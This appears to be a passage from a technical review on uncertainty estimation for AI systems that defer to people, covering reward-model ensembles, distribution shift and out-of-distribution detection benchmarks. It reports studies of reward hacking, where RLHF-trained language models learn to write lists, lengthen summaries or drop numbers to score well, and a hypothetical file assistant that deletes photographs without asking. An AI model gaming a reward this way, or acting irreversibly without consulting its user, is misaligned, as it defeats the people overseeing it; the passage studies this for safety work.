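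Lawal and colleagues tuned every method on familiar data, as an engineer would have to before deployment. Improvements from tuning carried over to mild shifts, but the rank correlation between improvement on familiar data and improvement under severe shifts was only 0.04. Testing on familiar cases is therefore a poor way to choose an estimator for unfamiliar ones.

Text classifiers can also rank inputs well while giving poorly calibrated probabilities. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) tested an automated toxicity moderator on 7,599 comments from another platform, labelled for hate speech rather than toxicity. The moderator still ranked the comments well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but its probabilities remained overconfident, with an ECE of 0.29, so a fixed cut-off would be unreliable.

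The moderator also used a signal to predict which comments human raters would disagree about, based on how much its scores for different aspects of a comment varied. On the new platform, this signal's AUROC was 0.52, barely better than chance. The paper attributes this to the change of task, because those aspects no longer matched what the raters disagreed about. Here the ranking failed too, so the signal could not reliably identify the comments people see differently.

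### Agreement between networks as a gauge of accuracy

Designers could reset a threshold after a shift if they knew how much accuracy had fallen, but measuring accuracy requires correct answers from the new setting. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate accuracy without those answers by comparing hundreds of networks on more than 20 shifted datasets. Earlier work had shown that on many such datasets, a network's accuracy on new data is a nearly linear function of its accuracy on familiar data. Baek and colleagues found that where this holds, the rate at which two networks give the same answer on new data is related to their rate on familiar data by nearly the same line. Designers can measure agreement without labels, so they can use it to estimate the line and predict accuracy on the new data.

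The line is straight after a conversion that stretches out percentages near 0 and 100:

Φ⁻¹(rate on new data) = a × Φ⁻¹(rate on familiar data) + b

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. For animal-and-vehicle photos in fog, the agreement line had slope a = 0.870 and intercept b = −0.239. By that line, a network that is right on 93% of clear photos would be right on about 85.2% of foggy ones. The line fitted to the networks' actual accuracy gives 84.2%.

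On the eight datasets where the relation held, a refined version of this method predicted accuracy with an average error of 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points. The raw agreement rate was a much worse estimate. On satellite images, its average error was 9.0 points, compared with 1.3 for the line-based estimate.

The accuracy estimate describes a whole batch of cases and does not identify the risky ones. But combined with an ensemble's ranking of cases by risk, it could help set the threshold for deferring to a person. If accuracy has probably fallen to 85%, the system should pass at least the riskiest 15% of cases to a person, and more if its ranking is imperfect.

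The relation between agreement and accuracy fails on some real shifts. On images of tissue from an unfamiliar hospital, networks that had been equally accurate on familiar hospitals varied widely in accuracy, and neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line. The accuracy predictions were off by 5.5 points on average. Users can detect this kind of failure because they can see without labels that the agreement rates are scattered. The matching lines also appeared only for neural networks, and Baek and colleagues have not fully explained why.

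Another failure is harder to notice. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) studied copies of one large pretrained model that each received a little further training on a task, as most language models do. The copies differed only in the order of their training examples, or only in which examples they used. Their agreement still followed a straight line, but on new data it fell much less than their accuracy did. Someone who checked only that the line was straight would overestimate accuracy, because the copies still shared mistakes.

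Giving each copy a different random final layer largely fixed this. When language models answered questions about Amazon reviews after training on a different source, the predictions had an average relative error of 6.3% with this method, compared with 10.3% for copies that differed in data order and 16.2% for copies that saw different examples. On language tasks, comparing models that started from different pretrained models also restored the relation.

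Training models to agree on familiar data and differ on new data can prompt useful questions and also show how serious a shift is. The more a second model can contradict the first, the less we can infer about the new cases from the familiar data. Computers cannot maximise disagreement directly, so they maximise a smoother substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that maximising the existing substitutes can fail to find the largest disagreement, which would make a shift look safer than it is. They propose a substitute without this flaw, and it gave more accurate estimates in their tests.

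## Uncertainty in networks that learn what people want

The networks in the previous section mostly predicted things that people can check, such as what a photo shows or how much power a ship's engine uses. The robot in the off-switch game has to estimate U, the worth of an action to a person, which nobody can measure directly. Engineers usually estimate it with a reward model, a network trained on human judgements to score how good an outcome or answer is. Most of the evidence about reward models comes from text because developers commonly use them to train language models.

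### From comparisons to a belief

People find it easier to choose between two answers than to give each one a number, so developers collect comparisons. For example, a person reads two summaries of the same post and picks the better one. The reward model gives each summary a score r, and a formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

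If option A scores 2 and option B scores 1, the network predicts a 73% chance that a person chooses A. Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability it gives to the choices people made.

The off-switch game uses the same formula for the chance that a human who sometimes errs will allow an action, since she is choosing between the action and doing nothing. People may choose consistently because one answer is much better or because they rarely make mistakes, and the reward model can't separate these two causes. Its scores therefore measure value in units of β, which describes how error-prone people are. In those units, the rule that a robot should ask when σ² > 2β|μ| becomes σ² > 2|μ|. Designers then don't need to estimate β separately, as long as the person who answers the robot's questions is as error-prone as the people who made the comparisons.

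Comparisons do not determine where zero lies on the score scale. Adding 10 to the scores of both summaries leaves every prediction unchanged, but the robot needs to know whether U is positive. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this also causes trouble for ensembles, because members with different offsets will give different scores even when they agree about every comparison. They add a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. This makes the members' scores comparable, but zero then stands for something like a typical answer to the prompt. A designer who wanted the scores to guide deference could include "do nothing" among the options that people compare, and measure every other score relative to it.

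An ensemble of such models gives a neural version of the robot's belief. Suppose five reward models score deleting a folder, compared with leaving it alone, at 4, 3, 5, −3 and 1. The mean is 2 and the variance is 8, which is above the threshold of 4, so the file assistant asks. If the scores were 2, 2, 3, 1 and 2, the mean would still be 2 but the variance would be 0.4, so the assistant would delete the folder without asking. The design works if the models' scores differ where their average is wrong.

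### How well the spread tracks error

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They took a pretrained language model, replaced its last layer with a random one that outputs a score, and trained the whole network on human comparisons. Each ensemble member started with a different random last layer and, in most experiments, was trained on a different random half of the data. The language models had between 117 million and 1.3 billion weights, and the full training set contained 92,858 comparisons.

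The predicted probabilities were well calibrated, and calibration improved with larger models and larger training sets. But the models agreed with people's choices on only 61% to 65% of the test comparisons, so good calibration mostly meant assigning many comparisons probabilities near 50%. Good calibration does not show that the ensemble members disagree in the right places.

Gleave and Irving first used the ensemble for active learning, in which the system chooses the examples that people label. The system could request 4,096 labels, choosing each comparison from 16 random candidates. The researchers tried picking the comparison whose predicted probability was closest to 50%, the one on which the ensemble members disagreed most, and the one that a randomly chosen member scored highest. None of these methods did significantly better than picking at random. A similar ensemble had helped in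 about three quarters of the simulated robot and video-game tasks that Paul Christiano and colleagues tried in 2017.

Active learning can fail even when the uncertainty estimate is good, for instance if all the comparisons are equally informative. Gleave and Irving therefore tested the estimate directly. They trained one reward model on all the comparisons and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those probabilities, and compared the members' disagreement on each example with the size of the ensemble's error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and rose to at most 0.36 with 42 members, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error.

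For deference, a correlation of 0.36 is useful but weak. If disagreement and error followed a joint bell curve with that correlation, a system that deferred to humans on the 10% of cases with the most disagreement would catch about a quarter of the 10% with the largest errors, compared with a tenth of them if it chose cases at random. This estimate may be optimistic, because the experiment measured error against another reward model, so mistakes that model shared with the ensemble would not count as errors.

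Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model further on a specific task, needs few examples because the network stays close to where it started, but this also keeps the members similar. They conclude that developers may need to pretrain several models or find estimators that work with similar members. Their experiment doesn't establish the cause, since they didn't compare members with different pretraining.

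Newer work also finds that uncertainty alone is a poor guide to which comparisons to collect. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt, then used an ensemble of small networks on top of one fixed model to choose two answers for a judge to compare. The table shows how much a language model and a reward model improved after training on the comparisons collected with each way of choosing. Before this training, the language model's average score was 0.506 and the reward model's was 0.290.

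| How the pair was chosen | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest optimistic gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst answers, according to the judge | +0.111 | +0.318 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair of answers worked worse than choosing at random for the language model. For the reward model, the two methods differed by less than 0.02, which Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise. Choosing the pair with the largest optimistic gap, which combines the predicted difference in quality with the uncertainty about it, worked much better. But pairing the judge's best and worst answers worked nearly as well without any uncertainty estimate, so the difference in quality probably matters more than the uncertainty. The researchers explain that comparing two similarly strong answers teaches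 a model little because the label is mostly noise.

This evidence is a limited test of deference. The judge was itself a language model, and a question useful for training may not prevent a bad action. For example, a robot unsure whether to delete a folder should ask, even if the answer would teach it nothing about other folders.

### One base model or five

Eisenstein and colleagues ran the comparison that would test Gleave and Irving's conjecture. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights. The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which set their starting weights and the sample of text they saw. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times on human judgements, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size.

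On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For the largest models on Reddit summaries, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the models often disagreed about which of many answers was best. When two of these models each chose from the same 16 summaries, they picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 40% of the time if they did not.

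The researchers then built ensembles of five models that shared a base and ensembles of five that did not. A language model wrote 64 summaries, or 32 replies in the dialogue task, and the ensemble picked the one with the highest average score. The table shows how often a larger reward model rated the chosen answer above an ordinary answer from the same language model.

| Reward model that chose the answer | Summaries | Dialogue |
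|---|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Ensembles whose members had different pretraining did best, as Gleave and Irving's conjecture would predict. The evaluator was trained on the same human comparisons as the models it judged, so it may have shared some of their errors, but a separate language model that was not trained on those comparisons also preferred the ensembles' choices to those of single models.

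These gains come mainly from averaging. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting the members' standard deviation from the average score, which penalises answers that the members disagree about. For the largest models with different pretraining, this gave win rates of 89.5% for summaries and 79.7% for dialogue, slightly lower than the plain average, though it helped slightly with the smallest models on summaries. If disagreement had reliably marked bad answers, penalising it should have helped more. So an ensemble can improve a system's guesses without giving it a good signal for when to ask a human.

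### Errors that every member shares

Developers also use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model by trial and error to write answers that score highly. The training includes a penalty for moving far from the original model. A weaker penalty gives the language model more freedom to engage in reward hacking, which means finding answers that score well without being good.

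Ensembles made this less severe. When Eisenstein and colleagues cut the penalty to a quarter of its strength in the dialogue task with the smallest reward models, the evaluator's score fell from 1.43 to −0.35 with a single reward model and from 1.50 to 0.04 with five models that shared a base. With five separately pretrained models, it fell only from 1.51 to 1.22.

But the researchers also found five habits in the language models' writing that ensembles did not prevent. In the dialogue task, about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons were lists, and people preferred them no more often than other answers. After training against the ensemble, about half of the language model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the original posts. When the researchers trained a model to write factually accurate summaries of news articles, the summaries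 became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual errors.

The researchers found these habits by inspection and measured them by how far the answers differed from the human comparisons. They did not ask people to rate the results, so some of the lists may have been improvements. Disagreement within the ensemble would still have given a system little reason to check with people, because the ensemble's members tended to reward the same habits.

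Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how ensembles behave far from their training data. Members disagree about cases near the boundary between good and bad answers, but farther away they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. If slightly longer summaries were slightly better in the comparisons, every member may learn that longer is better, and none was trained on a summary long enough to show otherwise. They expect Monte Carlo dropout to have the same weakness and recommend methods that account for distance from the training data.

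An ensemble worked much better in a simple environment from *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023). An agent moves between two rooms connected by a doorway and is rewarded for staying in the inside room. A reward model learned from comparisons between pieces of the agent's behavior, and a computer made these comparisons using the true reward. The researchers then froze the reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

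With a single reward model, some of the new agents did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. The original agents had mostly stayed inside, so the data contained little information about the outside room, and a single network sometimes gave places there a very high score by accident. The new agent then went to those places. With the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original.

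The two results are consistent if the errors had different sources. In the two-room environment, each place had its own separate input to the network, so the score of an unvisited place depended largely on the network's random starting weights. The five networks therefore made different mistakes, and averaging reduced them. In the language experiments, all the networks were trained on the same human comparisons and could learn the same misleading pattern from them, which averaging does not correct.

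McKinney and colleagues warn that their fix may not carry over to larger problems. They also found a failure in a simulated running robot that came from the data. When the original agent trained for longer between rounds of comparisons, it performed better, but the frozen reward model was worse at training new agents. They suggest that the comparisons came to contain mostly good running, so the reward model learned little about the clumsy movements every new agent starts with.

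### Why searching for high scores makes things worse

Most tests of uncertainty under distribution shift use new data collected without looking for the network's weak points. A system that chooses its own actions creates its own shift by searching for actions that score highly. An action can score highly because it is good or because the reward model is wrong about it.

Suppose the file assistant generates plans for tidying a disk and carries out the one that its five reward models score highest on average. One plan in a thousand deletes the owner's photographs and leaves very neat folders, and all five models score it above every other plan because people approved of neat folders in the training data. The chance that the assistant deletes the photographs is 0.1% if it considers one plan, 6% if it considers 64, and 63% if it considers 1,000. It doesn't ask the owner first, because the models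 agree. Ranking plans by the lowest score that any model gives, a simple form of worst-case planning, doesn't help.

An error that only one member makes is less dangerous. If one model scores a bad plan at 10 and the other four score it at −5, the average is −2, so the assistant is unlikely to choose it. The ensemble removes many individual errors, leaving the search with the errors the members share.

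Eisenstein and colleagues' results show part of this process. The table shows the average score that one of their largest reward models gave the summaries it chose, and the average scores that other models gave those same summaries.

| Summaries to choose from | Model that chose | Models with the same pretraining | Models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
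| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

When a model chose among four summaries, it scored its choice 0.27 higher than separately pretrained models did. With 64 summaries, the difference was 0.53. Models that shared a pretrained base with the choosing model differed from it by less than half as much, so an ensemble of them would miss most of the overestimate. Separately pretrained models might also miss some of it, because they learned from the same comparisons. The gap between models persisted as they grew from 220 million to 3 billion weights.

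The growing gap partly helps deference, because it means that disagreement rises as the search moves further from ordinary answers. Disagreement between reward models also rose during RLHF, especially when the penalty was weak. But search also raises the mean score, and the higher the mean, the more variance is needed before asking becomes the better choice. That threshold rises from 1.4 at a mean of 0.7 to 4.8 at a mean of 2.4.

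One safeguard is to keep a system close to behavior that people have already judged, where the reward model should be more reliable. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that this can backfire. They trained a 14-billion-weight language model directly on human-preference data at three levels of conservatism, meaning how strongly the training held it to its original behavior. They trained each version further against an ensemble of three reward models and tracked its real performance on school maths problems. They measured cumulative reward hacking at 31 for the least conservative version, 43 for the middle one and 146 for the most conservative.

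The ensemble's average spread rose from 1.80 to 2.03 and then 2.09 across the three versions, although the more conservative models' answers were closer to the reward models' training data. If this is right, distance from the training data would have been the wrong warning signal here, and disagreement would have been a better one. But the spread rose by only 16% while the measure of hacking nearly quintupled, so a threshold on disagreement would have had only a small change to detect.

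The evidence for the paradox is weak. The study has only three settings and one family of models. Sahoo and colleagues explain the paradox by saying that conservative training makes a model's answers less varied, but the measured variety was nearly the same at all three levels of conservatism, and the proof in the appendix shows variety rising with conservatism. The gap between the reward models' score and real performance was negative for most of the training. Sahoo and colleagues interpret this as the reward models overestimating performance, but by their definition it means the reward models underestimated it. The paper is a reason to test the common assumption that staying close to familiar behavior is safe, but it is not good evidence that the assumption is false.

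### An agent with a belief about its user's goal

Reward models usually score an answer without forming a belief about what a particular user wants. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a neural agent that does form one. Their setting is an assistance game, which belongs to the same family of models as the off-switch game. A person builds a house in an environment based on Minecraft, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400 possible houses. Both players gain one point for each correct block change and lose one for each incorrect change.

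The assistant's network estimates the probability that each type of block belongs at each location. It also predicts the person's next action, suggests actions for the assistant and estimates how well the rest of the game will go. Before acting, the assistant can use these predictions to simulate possible futures and pick a promising action, much as chess and Go programs do. The researchers trained the network with a simulated person based on 18 recorded sessions with five people.

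Separating the belief from the choice of action helped the assistant build more of the house. AssistanceZero built about 27% of it, while a standard learning method that had to learn both at once produced assistants that built between 0% and 7% in the same test. Building at random usually lost points, so the assistants trained with the standard method learned to do very little.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with real people, who each built the same house four times, once alone and once each with AssistanceZero, an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and a human expert. On a five-point scale, people rated the expert's helpfulness at 4.0, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the imitator's at 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When it made a wall too tall and the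 person removed one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

This is good evidence that a neural network can hold a useful belief about a complicated goal and revise it when a person objects, but much weaker evidence that the belief is reliable in unfamiliar situations. The houses in the tests were new to the assistant, but they came from the same collection as the training houses. The real people differed from the simulated one, but they had the same kind of goal. The main results also measure how much the assistant helped, which depends on its best guesses as well as its stated probabilities, so an assistant could score well while being overconfident about kinds of roofs it had never seen.

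During training, the network's predictions of the goal fitted the most recent houses too closely, so the researchers added a penalty for moving away from its earlier predictions. The assistant had little reason to wait for permission, because a wrong block lowers the score by one point and anybody can remove it. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the same approach could train language models to ask clarifying questions, but they have not tried it.

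### Uncertainty about how to learn what people want

Even an ensemble that worked perfectly would not capture uncertainty about whether its training target reflects what people want. Its members all learn to predict the same thing, such as which of two summaries a paid rater will choose, and their disagreement measures how well the data determine that prediction. With enough comparisons and good training, they would come to agree whether or not the raters' choices reflected what people want.

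Human values have no label that people can check, as they can for a photo of a cat, so designers have to choose a procedure for learning them. Designers could ask people for quick comparisons, ask them again after a week's thought, or watch what they do. Each procedure gives somewhat different answers, and no amount of data from one shows whether another would have been better.

Suppose the file assistant has five reward models trained on people's quick judgements of how tidy a disk looked, and five trained on which folders people later tried to recover. The first group scores the deletion of some old folders at 4 on average and the second scores it at −6, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The assistant would delete the folders if it used only the first group and leave them alone if it used only the second, without asking in either case. If it gave both groups equal weight, the mean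 would be −1 and the variance about 25, far above the threshold of 2, so it would ask.

On this view, training is a form of communication. The designers are trying to tell the system something through their choice of data and architecture, and the system should be uncertain about what they meant. An ensemble whose members differ only in their random seed doesn't capture this uncertainty, because all its members are based on the same interpretation of those choices.

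Designers could widen the ensemble to include several procedures, as in the example, but somebody would have to decide which to include and how much weight to give each. If all of them miss something people care about, the robot is in the same position as the one in Carey's game whose list of payoffs left out the harmful case. Still, Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that even modest steps would help. Changing only the random seed used in pretraining revealed disagreement that repeated fine-tuning had hidden, even though the models had the same architecture and learned from the same human judgements.

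## Whether novelty-detection benchmarks test the novelty that matters

Before letting a system rely on any uncertainty estimate, a designer has to check that the estimate rises in unfamiliar situations. Researchers usually check this on benchmarks for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of identifying inputs that come from a different source than the training data. This differs slightly from what a system that defers needs to do, which is to identify situations in which a person would want it to do something other than what it has learned.

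### How researchers score novelty detection

To build an OOD benchmark, researchers train a classifier on one dataset, which they treat as familiar, and choose other datasets with none of the same categories to treat as foreign. A detector scores each test image for unfamiliarity using, for instance, the classifier's confidence or the distance between the image's features and those of the training images. The researchers then measure how well the scores separate familiar images from foreign ones.

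Novelty-detection benchmarks usually report two numbers. AUROC is the chance that a foreign image gets a higher novelty score than a familiar one. FPR@95 is the share of foreign images that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images. A detector that scored images at random would accept 95% of the foreign ones, and a perfect detector would accept none.

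A detector with a fairly high AUROC can still have a poor FPR@95, which is the share of foreign images it accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 accepts about 67% of foreign images at that threshold. The share is 43% at an AUROC of 0.90 and 5% at 0.99.

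Many researchers use a benchmark suite called OpenOOD. Its first version, described in *OpenOOD* (2022), sorts unfamiliar datasets into near and far. Near datasets differ from the familiar one only in the categories they show, a difference researchers call semantic shift. Far datasets also look obviously different. For a classifier of animals and vehicles, other small photos of objects are near, while handwritten digits, house numbers and pictures of textures are far.

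*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended the suite to ImageNet and to nearly 40 detection methods. It removed foreign images that overlapped with familiar categories and set aside separate foreign images for tuning the detectors. In the earlier version, some foreign categories appeared in both the images available for training detectors and the test images, which turned novelty detection into ordinary classification. ImageNet's 1,000 categories are too varied to judge by meaning which other categories are near, so the researchers called a dataset near if it was hard for existing detectors. They also define FPR@95 the other way round, as the share of familiar images flagged by a threshold that catches 95% of foreign ones, so published figures are not always comparable.

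The extended suite includes a test called full-spectrum detection, which adds images of familiar classes that have undergone covariate shift. *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) lists the additions for ImageNet as damaged photos, pictures in other styles, and newly collected photos. A good detector should accept a blurry photo of a dog as familiar because it still shows a dog. Zhang and colleagues found this version much harder for every method they tried, and no method was best on all datasets.

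Detectors have improved since. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared twelve detectors on the ImageNet datasets, averaging over three networks. At the usual threshold, plain softmax confidence accepted 60% of foreign images, while their own method, the best of the twelve, accepted 39%. Their method's rate ranged from 13% on photos of plant species to 76% on the hardest near dataset.

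### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scores cannot fix these detectors because the underlying classifiers learned a different task. Distance-based scores measure whether an input's features lie far from those of the training images, and confidence-based scores measure how sure the classifier is about which of its own labels to assign. Neither measures whether the input came from a different source. Training only teaches a classifier to tell its own categories apart, so it may never learn the features that would show an image came from elsewhere.

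In one experiment, a network trained on photos of airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. A score based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the training features, adjusted for how much each feature normally varies, had an AUROC of 0.537 at picking out the dogs, barely better than chance. The features that separate a cat from a truck usually fit a dog as well, a problem called feature collapse. In a similar test, a smaller network trained only on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

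Because a network with only three categories needs to learn very little, Li and colleagues also tested 14 networks that classify ImageNet's 1,000 categories, using three datasets of unfamiliar images. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, softmax confidence accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones on average. Three other scores computed from the classifier's outputs each accepted more than 60%.

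The effect of these rates on the person answering questions depends on how rare novel cases are. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 10 of them novel. At this threshold, it defers on about 50 of the 990 familiar cases. With an FPR@95 above 60%, it acts without asking on at least 6 of the 10 novel ones. At 66.5%, the person answers about 53 questions, and only 3 or 4 of them are about novel cases.

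This is still much better than chance, because 53 questions asked at random would reach a novel case only about half the time. But if the familiar cases need no help, asking is worthwhile only when the harm from one missed case exceeds the burden of about 16 questions. With Pasarkar and Dieng's average of 39%, the threshold is about nine questions. A system that deletes files irreversibly could meet that condition, but one that chooses playlists probably could not.

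Novelty-detection benchmarks assume that familiar cases need no help, which penalizes confidence-based scores too harshly. Li and colleagues found that ImageNet photos to which several labels apply, such as a photo that shows two kinds of object, produce high uncertainty although they are familiar. Uncertainty scores separated these photos from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. This is a failure of novelty detection, but it may not be a failure for deference, because a system that cannot tell which of two answers a person wants has a good reason to ask her, however familiar the picture is.

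### More data, practice on outliers, and bigger networks

Li and colleagues find that none of the usual remedies solves the basic problem. One remedy is to use only epistemic uncertainty, which should be low near the training data and high elsewhere. They trained a new last layer on the features of an ImageNet network to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks, then applied the Laplace approximation to that layer. As they added training examples, the Gaussian distribution over the layer's weights narrowed and the detection of unfamiliar images got worse, approaching that of a network with no uncertainty about its weights.

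They conclude that even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would not detect novelty, since unlimited familiar data would eliminate the uncertainty while novel inputs would still exist. The argument holds for their last layer, where familiar images use all the weights, but not in general, because familiar data remove uncertainty only about what varies in them. In Izmailov and colleagues' example of digit images with black corners, no number of such images determines the weights attached to the corner pixels, so exact inference leaves uncertainty about an image with a bright corner.

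The experiment still points to a practical problem for an assistant that keeps learning. As it collects more ordinary folders each month, its uncertainty about its weights shrinks, even though nothing in those folders justifies more confidence about strange ones.

Another remedy, outlier exposure, also trains the classifier to give every label equal probability on a set of foreign images. This improved detection on most of the foreign datasets that Li and colleagues tried, but not on handwritten digits, probably because digits look so unlike the natural photos in the outlier set. On altered versions of familiar photos, however, the network was more than 10% less accurate than one trained in the ordinary way, and it was also less accurate on unaltered photos. A system trained like this would ask for help more often, but it would also be unsure in situations that it could otherwise have handled.

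Designers can instead add a category for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra category. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The extra category covers unfamiliar inputs that resemble the designer's examples, but a designer who could list good examples of the unfamiliar inputs the network will meet would have less need for a detector.

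Scale helps more than the other remedies, since larger networks with more varied training learn more features. To find the limit of how well these features can separate familiar from foreign images, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the features of both, which no designer could do in advance. On a difficult near dataset, this classifier had an AUROC below 0.95 even with the largest network's features. The practical detectors, which used every feature, including many irrelevant to the difference, did worse. Choosing the relevant features improved the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than ten percentage points on average, but the best choice was different for each foreign dataset.

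Some of the gains from scale may also come from overlap between the training and test data. Several networks improved sharply on the near dataset after training on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which its images came, so the "foreign" images were not new to those networks. The same doubt applies to any system trained on much of the internet, because its designers may not know what its training data included.

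### Detectors that recognise the dataset

Some detectors learn from examples of foreign images, and researchers normally test them on other images from the same foreign dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, instead fitted each detector to some foreign datasets and tested it on a different one. They used 11 networks for ImageNet and 6 for CIFAR-100, a set of small photos of a hundred kinds of object. The table gives the AUROC as a percentage.

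| What the detector fits | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant, tuned on the validation set | 89.40 | 89.41 | 80.74 | 80.73 |
| Weights for 13 summary scores | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Weights for all the network's features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

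On ImageNet, the most flexible detector in the table looked nearly perfect, but it lost about three quarters of its advantage over the unfitted detector when the foreign dataset was new. On CIFAR-100, it ended up worse than the unfitted one. The loss is larger at a threshold, where its FPR@95 rose from 5% to 35% on ImageNet and from 26% to 80% on CIFAR-100. If 10 of 1,000 decisions involved novel cases, a designer relying on the original CIFAR-100 figure would expect the detector to miss about 3 of them, but it would miss about 8.

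Lee and Kang attribute most of the loss to what the detector could learn about individual categories. Images from a foreign dataset tend to be close to particular familiar categories, so a detector given the distance to each category can learn to recognise that dataset. When they sorted each image's distances by size, the detector had the same numbers without the category each belonged to, and it lost much less on new datasets. Fitting the detector on more foreign datasets also reduced the loss, but the five or six that each benchmark offers were not enough to remove it.

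When the researchers tuned a single constant on the dataset that OpenOOD reserves for validation, the reported AUROC was not inflated. This result is slightly optimistic, because the validation dataset is also one of the test sets. Tuning the constant on the test dataset itself inflated the reported AUROC by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. The results still support keeping the fitted part of a detector very small and judging the detector on a kind of novelty that was not used to fit it.

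### Which novelty calls for a question

Even a detector that passed Lee and Kang's test would be detecting unfamiliar images, not whether a person would want something different. For example, the file assistant might have learned to delete old folders full of installers.

| | The owner wants what the assistant learned | The owner wants something else |
|---|---|---|
| Looks familiar | An old folder of installers. OpenOOD includes cases like this as its familiar test images. | An old folder of installers that the owner now needs as evidence in a dispute with the seller. OpenOOD has no such cases. |
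| Looks unusual | An old folder of installers with names in an alphabet the assistant has never met. Only the full-spectrum version of OpenOOD includes cases like this. | A folder of files in an unknown format, holding the only recordings of a relative's voice. OpenOOD's foreign datasets come closest to this. |

The assistant should act in the left-hand column and ask in the right-hand one. Both right-hand cells contain goal-relevant novelty, meaning a change that alters which action the person would want. Standard benchmarks compare the top-left cell with the bottom-right one. In that comparison, the cases that look unusual are also the ones where the answer changes, so a detector can score well by responding to appearance alone.

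To see how much this can hide, suppose the assistant encounters 1,000 folders. The owner wants to keep 20 of them, of which 10 look familiar and 10 look unusual. Of the 980 that should be removed, 900 look familiar and 80 look unusual. A detector that perfectly identifies unusual-looking folders has an AUROC of 1 for novelty. An assistant that asks about every folder the detector flags would ask about 90 folders, including only 10 of the 20 that the owner wants to keep. The detector's AUROC for identifying the folders she wants to keep is 0.71.

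The top-right cell is the hardest to test and probably the most dangerous. In the video game CoinRun, a well-known example, moving the coin changes what the agent should do while the screen still looks ordinary. Sometimes the input contains a small clue, such as one email about the dispute among thousands. In other cases the assistant has no information about the change, so the folder produces the same input as one that the owner would happily lose, and no score computed from that input can distinguish the two.

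Zhang and colleagues formally define out-of-distribution data over pairs of an input and its correct label, so a familiar input with a new correct answer counts. But the detector in their formal statement receives only the input, and the datasets in the suite contain novelty that shows in the input.

The foreign datasets do not fit the bottom-right cell exactly either. A classifier cannot be right about a category missing from its list, so every foreign image needs an answer it cannot give. But an agent chooses among actions, and one action may suit many categories. A self-driving car should brake for an animal it has never seen, as it would for a dog. An installer for an operating system released last month is a new kind of file, but the owner probably wants it deleted with the other installers. An agent that asked about each new category would ask many needless questions.

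Li and colleagues find the same difficulty with networks that estimate how common an input is. They imagine a familiar dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that tracks how common each breed is will generally treat any dog as about 100 times more novel than any cat, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect other species. Every new input differs from the old ones in some way, so somebody has to decide which differences count, and they conclude that the definition of OOD is ultimately up to the user. For a system that defers to humans, the differences that count are those that change what a person wants, which is what the system was uncertain about in the first place.

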